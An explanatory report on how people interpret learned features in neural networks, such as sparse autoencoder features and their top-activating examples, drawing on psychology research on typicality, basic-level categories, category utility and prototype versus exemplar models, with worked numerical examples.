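# Which learned features people can understand, judged by research on human categories

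## Features, categories and what it means to understand one

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's internal state at that point. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers should stand for. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, and the internal states take whatever form helps produce those outputs. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these states represent.

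A feature is a unit inside a trained network, or a direction in the space of the network's internal states, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many units. The feature's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to an input, usually zero or close to it on most inputs and high on a few. One feature might be active on text in Arabic script, another on photographs of wheels, and another on a mixture that no one can describe. Each divides inputs into those that activate it and those that don't, much as the category *fruit* divides the world into fruit and everything else. Psychologists have studied for more than half a century how people learn and use categories, and their findings bear on which learned features a person can come to understand.

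Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reserves the word for internal structures that correspond to a concept people can interpret. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), defines a feature by its geometry alone and treats what the feature means as an open empirical question. The geometric definition suits this report better, because the other makes every feature understandable by definition.

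### From single neurons to sparse autoencoders

Many neurons, the single units of a network, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This often makes them poor candidates for features, even though they are the obvious place to look. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

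The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere, so measuring one also picks up a little of others. If each feature is rarely active, this interference is rare and does little harm.

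Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for A alone, the network predicts A's word perfectly and gives the other three words equal probability the rest of the time, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always gives two words equal probability, and the penalty falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

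Either way, neurons are the wrong place to stop. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues turned to a tool that searches for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features out of many. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set out the computation, which in simplified notation is:

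$$z = \sigma(Ex + a), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights $E$, adds a constant $a$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives the sparse code $z$, a long list in which each entry is the activation of one feature. Each feature has a direction, which is a column of $D$. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its activation, adds up the results, and adds a constant $c$ to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. In the standard version, training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the total activation in $z$, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each state accurately from few features.

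Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders, with 512 to 131,072 features each, on a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model. One feature is active on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

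### How people see a feature

An autoencoder's features are numbered but not labeled, and nothing in its training rewards features for making sense to people. The standard way to find out what a feature responds to is to run a large dataset through the model and collect the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active. A person then looks for what these examples have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the resulting explanation as a hypothesis about what activates the feature, because the examples show only a correlation.

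The hypothesis is usually written as a feature description, a phrase such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". Researchers first wrote these descriptions by hand. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), they later had language models write them to cover more features. For many features, a person therefore sees a page of top examples with a machine-written phrase above it.

Such a page shows only the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), a feature may respond to several kinds of input, and its description depends largely on which kind happens to appear among the top examples. Inputs that activate a feature weakly can also look quite different from those that activate it strongly. When the Arabic feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script; when it was barely active, 25% were. Someone who saw only the top examples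 would conclude that the feature responds almost exclusively to Arabic script.

### A feature as a category

Suppose a feature in an image model activates strongly on photographs of golden retrievers and weakly on a few awkward shots of them, such as a wet puppy or a dog half behind a sofa. It is inactive on every other breed, including yellow Labradors. A feature this narrow is at least plausible, since *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes "dog" as a parent feature with a child feature for each breed.

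One can treat this feature as a category whose members are the inputs that activate it, with activation as the degree of membership. Real features show this kind of gradation. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature of the language model Llama 3.1 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee. In order from least to most related, the examples were quantum fluctuations, people chatting in bistros, a woman ordering a macchiato, and a man sipping cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both the highest and the average activation rose at each step.

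Human categories, however, are graded in more than one way, and psychologists distinguish how typical something is of a category from how far it belongs to it. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024), a review by a psychologist who has worked on the subject since the 1970s, uses fish as an example. People rate whales as more typical of fish than their willingness to call them fish would suggest, and the reverse is true of seahorses. A feature has only one number, its activation, for both. A low activation also doesn't always indicate a marginal member. Three-quarters of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic feature were not in Arabic script, whereas a penguin is an atypical bird but still a bird.

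Features also have more exact boundaries than familiar categories such as *fruit*, though those boundaries are unfamiliar to people. People disagree about borderline members of everyday categories, and the same person may give a different answer when asked again later. A trained network gives the same activation each time it is run on the same input.

The comparison between features and human categories is weakest on what makes someone's use of a category correct. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A newly extracted feature has no name and no users. Hampton argues that the correct use of a human concept depends on the physical and social world, a community of speakers, or one person's own experience. For example, a biologist can correct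 someone who calls a whale a fish, and other speakers can correct someone who calls a stool a sofa. Nobody can do this for a new feature, so the only way to check a person's idea of it is to run more inputs and read the activations.

Human concepts also persist because they are useful, in law, trade or cooking for example, and a person who knows what a concept is used for can often guess whether it covers a new case. A feature may well have a use inside the network, but no one knows that use at the outset. Some features may not match anything people have a word for. Barez and colleagues allow for units of information that a network reuses across contexts and that have no natural human description, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that describing such structure may require new words.

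### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers call a feature interpretable on several different grounds, and the invented golden retriever feature helps to pull them apart.

A person may simply recognise a pattern. Almost anyone shown the twenty photographs that activate the feature most would see that they have something in common. This is weak evidence about the feature, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found with an early language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the ten were top-activating examples or random picks. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the 33 sets that most activated a randomly drawn direction, and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. The samples were small, but the near tie between neurons and random directions is hard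 to dismiss. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. The top sentences for one neuron were questions about the meaning of songs when they came from a question-and-answer website, and began with dates when they came from Wikipedia.

Next, a person may name the feature. "Golden retrievers" fits all twenty photographs, but so do "dogs", "yellow dogs" and, if the pictures happen to come from gardens, "pets on lawns". The top examples cannot show which name is right, because they include no photograph on which the feature is inactive. Ronge and colleagues found a real example of a misnamed feature in a later layer of the same Llama model. It was described as "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", and was active on "coffin".

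Prediction requires more of the person, who sees new photographs and says how the feature will respond to each. Some photographs are typical, such as an adult golden retriever in full view, and some are peripheral, such as the wet puppy. Others are near misses, which resemble the feature's examples but do not activate it, such as the yellow Labrador. Someone who settled on "dogs" will be right about the retriever and wrong about the Labrador. A person could also predict every response correctly without having a name for the feature. Comprehension here means knowing a feature's extent well enough to predict all three kinds of case, a standard that existing tests do not always use.

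Finally, a person may know what the feature does inside the model. Setting the golden retriever feature to zero might make the model less likely to output the breed's name, or it might change nothing if other features carry the same information. Bricken and colleagues note that an autoencoder's features could in principle reflect patterns in the training data without any bearing on how the network works, so only an intervention can show what a feature does. When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the "coff" feature and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, it wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

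In that case the effect matched the inputs that activate the feature, but the two can differ. In the formula above, the encoder's weights determine when a feature is active and the decoder's weights determine what it adds to the model's state. Liu and Deng treat these as separate operations. They found that many early-layer features in the same Llama model correspond to recognisable input words, but almost none promote a coherent group of output words. By the final layer, more than half of the features promote such a group. A person could therefore predict an early feature's activation very well and still have little idea of its effect.

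The psychology of categories is most useful for prediction, because a person who has seen some members of a category and must judge a new case is in much the same position as a person looking at a feature's top examples. Psychologists have three main accounts of how people make this judgment. On the prototype model, the person compares the new photograph with a summary of the golden retrievers seen so far, like an average dog. On the exemplar model, the person compares it with the particular golden retrievers they remember. On the theory view, background knowledge of causes and purposes explains why the members of a category belong together. A person who knows about breeding will therefore expect a shaved golden retriever to count and a yellow Labrador not to, whatever the two look like, but the feature may not activate on either.

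## Typical members and the basic level: experiments on everyday categories

English speakers already know the categories *fruit* and *furniture*, so psychologists can study how people use these categories without teaching them first. Two findings from this work are relevant to learned features. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, and they prefer categories of medium size, such as *chair*, to larger ones like *furniture* and smaller ones like *kitchen chair*. Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the main early experiments on both in the 1970s.

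### What makes a member typical

People readily agree that a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio is. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, set out to explain such judgments. A definition of furniture would not explain them, because every piece of furniture would satisfy it equally well. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested that the things a word refers to may resemble one another as relatives do, with some sharing a nose and others a chin, but no attribute common to them all. On this view, the most typical members of a category should be those that share the most attributes with the rest.

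To test this, Rosch and Mervis chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, covering the full range of typicality in ratings Rosch had already collected. The furniture list began with chair and sofa and ended with vase and telephone. Then 400 students wrote down the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and a member's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' scores. If a stool had only two attributes, one that ten pieces of furniture had and one that four had, it would score 14.

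In every category, the ranking by this score closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 for vegetables and 0.94 for weapons. Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Even an attribute shared by all members could be of little use for telling them from non-members, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

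To test whether shared attributes make a member typical, which a correlation can't show, Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much the members overlapped. People found the strings with more overlap easier to learn, recognised them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical.

In the same study, Rosch and Mervis also found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit the numbers were 16 and 0, and for clothing 21 and 0. People who heard about the experiment often insisted that all the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis suggested that these people were thinking of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. A page of top-activating examples could similarly make all of a feature's members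 seem to have a lot in common, if those examples are its typical members.

### Speed, agreement and inference

Typicality also predicts how people perform on other tasks. Rosch found that people are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) reproduced this result in *What some concepts might not be*.

How often people change their minds about membership also depends on typicality. *Concepts Don't Work That Way* describes a study in which the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people the same membership questions twice, two weeks apart. People changed less than 3% of their answers about clear members and clear non-members, but 22% of their answers about cases in between, such as whether an olive is a fruit or curtains are furniture. Carelessness would have affected the easy questions too, so the difference suggests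 that people were unsure where the category ends.

Typical members also support stronger inferences. For example, people who learn that robins have some disease should be more willing to conclude that birds in general have it than people who learn the same about penguins. In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, Rein, Goldwater and Markman describe this effect as consistent, but note that most of the evidence comes from categories whose average member is also the most typical one.

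In some categories the most typical member is far from average. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reported that typicality depends on ideals and frequency as well as on shared attributes. An ideal is an attribute that serves the category's purpose, whether or not many members have it. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, although very few foods come close. Frequency is how often people come across something as a member of the category. Ideals matter most obviously in categories people form for a goal, like diet foods, but they also affect typicality in ordinary categories.

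### Typicality without fuzzy boundaries

Armstrong and colleagues showed that these ratings are not evidence that everyday categories lack sharp boundaries. Alongside fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles, they tested four categories that have definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and confirmed the better examples faster. In a third experiment, new participants first judged that being an odd number was not a matter of degree, but still gave odd numbers graded ratings.

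To explain this, Armstrong and colleagues outlined a theory in which people have both a concept that determines what belongs to a category and a separate procedure for identifying members by whatever makes them easy to spot. Typicality would then come from the procedure, so even a category with perfectly sharp boundaries could have typical members.

The same procedure can also lead people to break a rule they know. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* describes research by the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan in which some participants took 798 for an odd number, even though they understood that only the last digit matters. Presumably they did so because two of its three digits are odd. Similarly, someone who knows that the invented feature from earlier responds to golden retrievers might still predict that it will be inactive on the wet puppy. Naming a feature correctly is therefore weak evidence that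 a person understands it, since they could still get its less typical cases wrong.

### The basic level

Typicality concerns the members of a single category, but an object also belongs to categories at several levels of generality. A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that one of these levels, which they called basic, has a special status. They called the categories above it superordinate and those below it subordinate.

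Their first experiment used 90 names from nine taxonomies, each with one superordinate category, three categories they expected to be basic, and two subordinates of each of those. For example, a taxonomy might have furniture at the top, then chair, table and lamp, then subordinates such as kitchen chair and floor lamp. Each of the 200 students saw nine names from a single level and listed the attributes of each. The researchers kept an attribute if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name had listed it for that name. Seven judges then checked which attributes were true at each level, and the researchers changed the count only when all seven agreed.

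| Taxonomy | Superordinate | Expected basic level | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

*Average number of attributes that members of a category have in common, after the judges' changes, from Rosch and colleagues.*

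The judges' final list contained no attributes common to all furniture. Chairs, tables and lamps had an average of 7.0 common attributes each, and more specific categories such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps had only 0.8 more. Fruit and the other artificial objects follow the same pattern, although vehicles fit it less well because moving from *car* to types such as *sports car* adds another five attributes. Fish, trees and birds don't follow the pattern.

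Lists of attributes might reflect how people use words more than what objects are like, so Rosch and colleagues also looked for the basic level in other ways. They asked students to describe the movements they make when using each object. Furniture in general had one movement in common, while its basic categories averaged 11.7 and its subordinate categories 12.3. The researchers also compared shapes by laying one object's outline over another's. Two cars overlapped far more than a car and a motorcycle did, and narrowing the category further brought a smaller gain. Basic categories were also the most general ones that people could recognise from an average of their members' outlines. Children learn the names of basic categories first, and adults usually use these names for pictures.

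### Measuring how useful a category is

According to a common explanation described in *Parts in object concepts* (Murphy, 1991), people prefer basic categories because they are both informative and distinctive. A category is informative if knowing that something belongs to it tells a person a lot about that thing, and distinctive if its members differ from those of neighbouring categories. *Chair* is both, whereas *furniture* is distinctive but uninformative, and *kitchen chair* is informative but easy to confuse with other kinds of chair.

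Rosch and colleagues tried to capture this balance with a measure called cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to a given category. Wings, for example, have high cue validity for birds because most things with wings are birds. A category's total cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of its attributes. They proposed that basic categories have the highest totals.

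A small invented example shows what goes wrong. A viewer sees eight photographs, two each of golden retrievers, poodles, sparrows and cars, and notices five attributes. All six animals have eyes, all four dogs have fur, paws and a muzzle, and both retrievers have a golden coat. For *dog*, the cue validity of eyes is 4/6, because four of the six things with eyes are dogs. The other four attributes each have a cue validity of 1, so the total is 4.67. For *animal*, all five attributes have a cue validity of 1, so the total is 5. The total for *dog* can never exceed the total for *animal*, because every dog is an animal and so no attribute can be better evidence for *dog* than for *animal*.

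Rosch and colleagues replied to this problem in a footnote, saying that the cue validity of a category is not a true probability. They meant how many attributes the members share and how few of those occur outside the category. If we count only the attributes that every member has, *dog* does score highest in the example, with 3.67 against 1 for *animal* and 2.83 for *golden retriever*. But this leaves out even an attribute that nine dogs in ten have, which fits poorly with the finding that most attributes belong to only some members.

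Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a better measure, category utility. It reverses the question, and measures how much better a person can predict an item's attributes after learning its category. For a category $c$ and attributes $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the formula is:

$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_k \left[P(f_k \mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2\right]$$

Here $P(f_k)$ is the proportion of all items that have an attribute, $P(f_k \mid c)$ is the proportion of the category's members that have it, and $P(c)$ is the proportion of items that belong to the category. The squares come from assuming that people guess an attribute as often as it occurs. If half of all dogs have a golden coat, a person who guesses "golden coat" for half of them at random will guess it correctly for a quarter. The sum is therefore how many more attributes a person can expect to guess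 correctly when they know the category. Multiplying by $P(c)$ favours categories that apply often.

For *dog* in the example, knowing the category raises the proportion with eyes from 6/8 to 1, the proportions with fur, paws and a muzzle from 4/8 to 1, and the proportion with a golden coat from 2/8 to 1/2:

$$CU(\text{dog}) = 0.5\,\left[(1 - 0.5625) + 3(1 - 0.25) + (0.25 - 0.0625)\right] \approx 1.44$$

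| Category | Share of photographs | Cue validity (all five attributes) | Extra attributes guessed | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 6/8 | 5.00 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 4/8 | 4.67 | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| Golden retriever | 2/8 | 2.83 | 3.63 | 0.91 |

*Dog* has the highest utility because it is reasonably informative and applies to a reasonable number of the photographs. *Golden retriever* is the most informative label but applies to only two of the photographs, while *animal* applies to six but gives little information. Corter and Gluck (1992) tested the measure on real data in *Explaining basic categories* and found that it correctly predicted the basic level in hierarchies of natural and artificial categories.

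Category utility still depends on someone's list of attributes. A viewer who notices different things will get different values for the same photographs.

### The puzzle of trees and birds

In the three biological taxonomies, the basic level was one step higher than Rosch and colleagues had expected. Students listed many attributes for trees, fish and birds in general, and few more for particular kinds such as *oak*, *trout* and *sparrow*. The researchers had expected these particular kinds to be basic because anthropologists had found that many languages first name plants at about this level. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch attributed the result to the students not knowing the attributes that distinguish, for example, an oak from a maple.

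*Conceptual organization*, by Medin and Waxman, accepts that as one possibility and suggests two others. People in a rainforest live among more species, so they may need finer categories. The methods also differed. Anthropologists relied mostly on names, whereas Rosch relied more on perceptual tasks, and these may not measure the same thing.

Experiments by Medin, John Coley and other colleagues support the last suggestion. The researchers told students in the United States that, for example, downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, and asked how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. The students' confidence dropped sharply between woodpeckers and birds. If *bird* were the basic level for this task, confidence should have held up as far as birds and dropped sharply at animals. They then ran much the same study with Itzaj Maya people in Guatemala, who know the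 forest around them very well, and got almost identical results.

Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, since students who knew little about woodpeckers still treated them as the natural place to stop generalising. The level people prefer for naming can apparently differ from the level at which they generalise.

### Parts

The attributes people list at each level differ in kind as well as number. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) took the attributes that Rosch's students had listed for objects and fruit and separated out the parts, such as the handle of a screwdriver or the legs of a chair. After judges had revised the lists, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. New lists for plants and animals showed a similar rise from the superordinate to the basic level. Before judges revised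 these lists, parts made up 25% of the attributes for plants and animals in general, 70% for categories like *tree* and *bird*, and 46% for particular kinds.

Parts also distinguish basic categories from one another. In a set of 20 kinds of vehicle, the median part belonged to three kinds, while the median non-part attribute belonged to six. Subordinate categories mostly share the same parts. When people mention parts at that level, they often add a detail, as in "red petals" instead of "petals".

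Tversky and Hemenway argued that parts matter because they connect how a thing looks with what it does. A handle, for example, is long, thin and about the size of a hand, and people use it for holding. Parts also largely determine an object's shape and how people move when they use it, which would explain why so many different measures pick out the same level.

When people listed attributes, they gave fewer parts for *desk lamp* than for *lamp*, although a desk lamp has all the parts of a lamp. Tversky and Hemenway concluded that people mention whatever distinguishes a thing from its likely alternatives. A trunk is worth mentioning for a tree, because grass has none, but not for a pine. The lists therefore show what people find useful to say at each level, not everything they know.

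Murphy asked whether people need parts to form a basic level, or whether parts just happen to cluster there in real objects. He made coloured paper rectangles with almost no parts and arranged them in a three-level hierarchy. Categories at the middle level differed from one another in several ways, including the kind of edge and the pattern inside. People still showed the usual preference for the middle level. In further experiments that included parts, size, colour and texture could strengthen the basic level's advantage or remove it, depending on whether they agreed with the parts.

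Murphy concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. His experiments suggest that parts help mainly because they come with many other attributes. The experiments used rectangles, which are very different from chairs and birds, so they don't show that parts are unimportant in everyday life.

### Experts

If the basic level depends on what people know, experts should have a different basic level from everyone else in their field of expertise. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, on both dogs and birds, so each group served as novices in the other's field.

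When asked to list attributes, the dog experts gave about 7.7 new ones for *dog* and another 7.8 for the average breed, across behaviours, body parts, sizes and colours. The bird experts gave about 8.8 for *dog* and 5.6 for the average breed. Experience had added knowledge mainly at the level of the breed.

Naming showed a similar change, but it was larger in bird experts than in dog experts. When asked to name pictures as quickly as possible, bird experts gave the specific name, such as "robin", for 74% of the birds, while dog experts named the breed for only 40% of the dogs. For animals outside their own field, the two groups together used specific names 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor thought the groups differed because birdwatchers mostly practise telling species apart, whereas dog experts tend to breed, train or groom one or two particular breeds.

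In a third task, people read a category name and then confirmed that a picture matched it. Dog experts took 608 milliseconds to confirm a dog's breed and 630 to confirm that it was a dog. For birds, they took 824 milliseconds to confirm the species and 737 to confirm *bird*. Bird experts showed the reverse pattern. Their times for birds were similar at both levels (635 and 616 milliseconds), but they confirmed *dog* clearly faster than the breed (638 against 731).

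Suppose a breeder looking at the eight photographs in the example notices four more attributes that only the golden retrievers have, such as the set of the ears. The category utility of *golden retriever* rises from 0.91 to 1.84, and that of *dog* from 1.44 to 1.81. The two levels become about equally useful, which roughly matches the response times. Tanaka and Taylor did not conclude that experts have a different basic level. Even to a breeder, *dog* remains the most general category whose members look alike, but experts can use the level below it just as easily.

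### Predictions for learned features

The most direct prediction is that people should find features of medium generality easiest to name. A feature active on dogs should be easier to name than one active on all animals, because animals share few visible attributes and a handful of examples will tend to suggest a narrower category. It should also be easier to name than one active only on golden retrievers, because many dogs of other breeds look similar. A researcher could define "medium" precisely by calculating a feature's category utility from attributes that people list.

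People may use narrower categories to predict than to name. In the enzyme experiments, people hesitated to extend a hidden property from woodpeckers to birds in general, and a feature's activation is also a hidden property. Someone who sees a feature activate on ten woodpeckers might call it "birds" and still expect it to be inactive on a duck. The name would then be a poor guide to the person's predictions, and a study that scored only names would not detect this.

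People should also find it easier to understand a feature that responds to an identifiable part, such as a wheel or a beak, than one that responds to a certain texture. Murphy's results suggest that this advantage should shrink or disappear if the texture reliably occurs with many other attributes that people notice. A fair test would therefore compare part and texture features that are equally informative to people about the input. The prediction is less clear for language models, because it is harder to say what counts as a part of a text.

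People should agree less about peripheral members. Two people who see the same examples of the golden retriever feature should agree about an adult dog in full view and disagree more about the wet puppy. Their answers about the puppy should also be less stable over time, as answers about olives and curtains were. Because a feature's boundary is exact, some of the conflicting answers will be wrong, and a test that uses only typical cases will overstate how well people predict the feature.

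The best level of detail for a feature should also depend on who is interpreting it. Tanaka and Taylor's design could test this almost unchanged. Researchers would give dog experts and birdwatchers the same set of features, some for dog breeds and some for bird species, and each group should predict better in its own field. If this is right, we have to say for whom a narrow feature is hard to understand. For example, a programmer might easily recognize a feature for one kind of programming error that means nothing to most people.

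All these predictions assume that people see a representative sample of what activates a feature, but the top-activating examples may not be representative. In Rosch and Mervis's experiments, the most typical members of a category had the attributes that were most widespread in it. The examples that activate a feature most strongly could instead be those closest to an ideal, such as an extreme value of one attribute. If the golden retriever feature became more active as the coat became more golden, the top photographs would show unusually golden dogs, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that the feature responds to colour.

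The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues examined fits either account. It activated most on sentences like one about a man sipping cappuccino in a coffeehouse, which is a clear example but also refers to coffee unusually often. A researcher could tell the two accounts apart by comparing the top examples with a random sample of all the inputs that activate the feature. If the top examples share attributes that most of the sample lacks, they are extremes, and people would learn more about what the feature covers from examples across the whole range of activation.

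## Learning a category from examples: prototypes, exemplars and rules

When people look at a page of top-activating examples and try to work out what the feature responds to, they are learning a new category. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s, mostly with categories they make up, so that they know every example a person has seen. In a typical experiment, people see one shape at a time, say whether it belongs to category A or category B, and find out whether they were right. Later they may have to sort new shapes.

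People in these experiments see both members and non-members of the category. A page of top-activating examples shows only members, so, other things being equal, people should learn less from it than the laboratory results suggest.

### Prototypes and exemplars

The prototype model and the exemplar model both treat each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are the item's attributes, such as size or brightness. In both, similarity falls as distance grows:

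$$s(x, y) = e^{-d(x, y)}$$

Here $d(x, y)$ is the distance between items $x$ and $y$. Similarity is 1 for identical items, 0.37 for items one unit apart, and below 0.01 for items five units apart.

On the prototype model, people remember only the average of each category. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages of categories A and B, the probability that a person puts a new item $x$ in A is:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{s(x, \mu_A)}{s(x, \mu_A) + s(x, \mu_B)}$$

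The exemplar model has no averages. In the version that Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), set out, a person compares $x$ with every remembered member of both categories and adds up the similarities:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x, a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x, a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x, b)}$$

Fuller versions of both models include numbers for how steeply similarity falls with distance and how much attention people pay to each attribute.

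The models' predictions differ most when a category has a member far from the others. Suppose items differ in one attribute, and a person has seen category members at 1, 2 and 9 and non-members at 5 and 6. The person then sees a new item at 8.5.

| What the person remembers | Distance from 8.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Member at 1 | 7.5 | 0.0006 |
| Member at 2 | 6.5 | 0.0015 |
| Member at 9 | 0.5 | 0.6065 |
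| Non-member at 5 | 3.5 | 0.0302 |
| Non-member at 6 | 2.5 | 0.0821 |
| Average member, at 4 | 4.5 | 0.0111 |
| Average non-member, at 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.0498 |

The exemplar model uses the first five rows and the prototype model uses the last two:

$$P_{\text{exemplar}} = \frac{0.6086}{0.6086 + 0.1123} \approx 0.84 \qquad P_{\text{prototype}} = \frac{0.0111}{0.0111 + 0.0498} \approx 0.18$$

In the exemplar model, the one member at 9 is enough to make the new item a probable member. In the prototype model, that member only moves the average to 4, which is closer to a non-member than to any member. The prototype model even gets the examples themselves wrong, giving the member at 9 a lower probability of membership (0.18) than the non-member at 5 (0.38).

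A feature can have an isolated pocket of this kind. For example, the golden retriever feature might also activate on teddy bears, and one teddy bear might appear on a page of retrievers. A viewer who summarizes the page as "golden retriever" will expect the feature to be inactive on the next teddy bear, while one who remembers the odd example will expect it to be active. Neither way of learning helps if the page contains only retrievers. Likewise, without the member at 9, both models give the new item a probability of about 0.02.

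### Which model fits people better

People are often most confident about how to classify a category's prototype, even if they have never seen it. This seems to be good evidence that they store a prototype. In a 1977 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people learned to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs by age, education and marital status. Afterwards, they were most confident about which club each of the two prototypes belonged to, although neither had appeared during training. The descriptions they were most confident they had seen were those that had appeared often.

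Other researchers concluded that people had learned an abstract summary as well as particular cases. Nosofsky showed that an exemplar model with one adjustable number produces both results. The model classifies a prototype confidently because it is close to many members of its own club and few members of the other club. Recognition in the model depends on closeness to everything the person has seen, and the frequent descriptions score higher on that measure. The model's rankings correlated with people's rankings at 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. A viewer's confidence about a typical case therefore does not prove that the viewer has a general idea of the feature.

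Most of these experiments used very simple items, but Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar used photographs of rocks in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (2020). They taught students ten kinds of igneous rock, with nine photographs of each, and tested them immediately and again a week later. The tests included the old photographs, new ones, and edited copies of some old ones, with the rock rotated, cropped and made slightly lighter or darker. All three types were about equally far from the prototypes, so the prototype model predicts equal accuracy. Students did best on the old photographs, worst on the new ones, and in between on the edited copies. The exemplar model also fitted the individual answers far better than the prototype model did, although it underestimated students' accuracy on the new photographs.

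Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths got a different result with everyday categories in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (2020). They had 2,570 people sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 50 per photograph. Many of the photographs were blurry enough for people to disagree, and the models had to predict how people's answers would be split among the categories.

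To place the photographs in a space, Battleday and colleagues tried raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of local edges, and the internal states of three neural networks. In every space, the prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, as long as they could give some dimensions more weight than others. This is surprising because the exemplar model compared each photograph with 1,000 members of every category, while the prototype models used only one average per category. The choice of space affected the results much more than the choice of model did.

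Battleday and colleagues traced the result partly to the number of dimensions. With equal weights, a prototype model divides two categories with a straight boundary. When items have only a few dimensions, a straight boundary often can't separate complicated categories, and the exemplar model does better than the prototype model as the number of examples grows. With hundreds of dimensions, there are many more ways to draw a straight boundary, and the two models did equally well in simulations with many examples.

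Adding a second attribute to the example above shows this. Suppose all three members score 4 on it, both non-members score 0, and the new item scores 4. The average member is now at (4, 4) and the average non-member at (5.5, 0). The new item is 4.5 units from the average member and 5 from the average non-member, so the prototype model's probability that it is a member rises from 0.18 to 0.62. The model now classifies all five examples correctly too.

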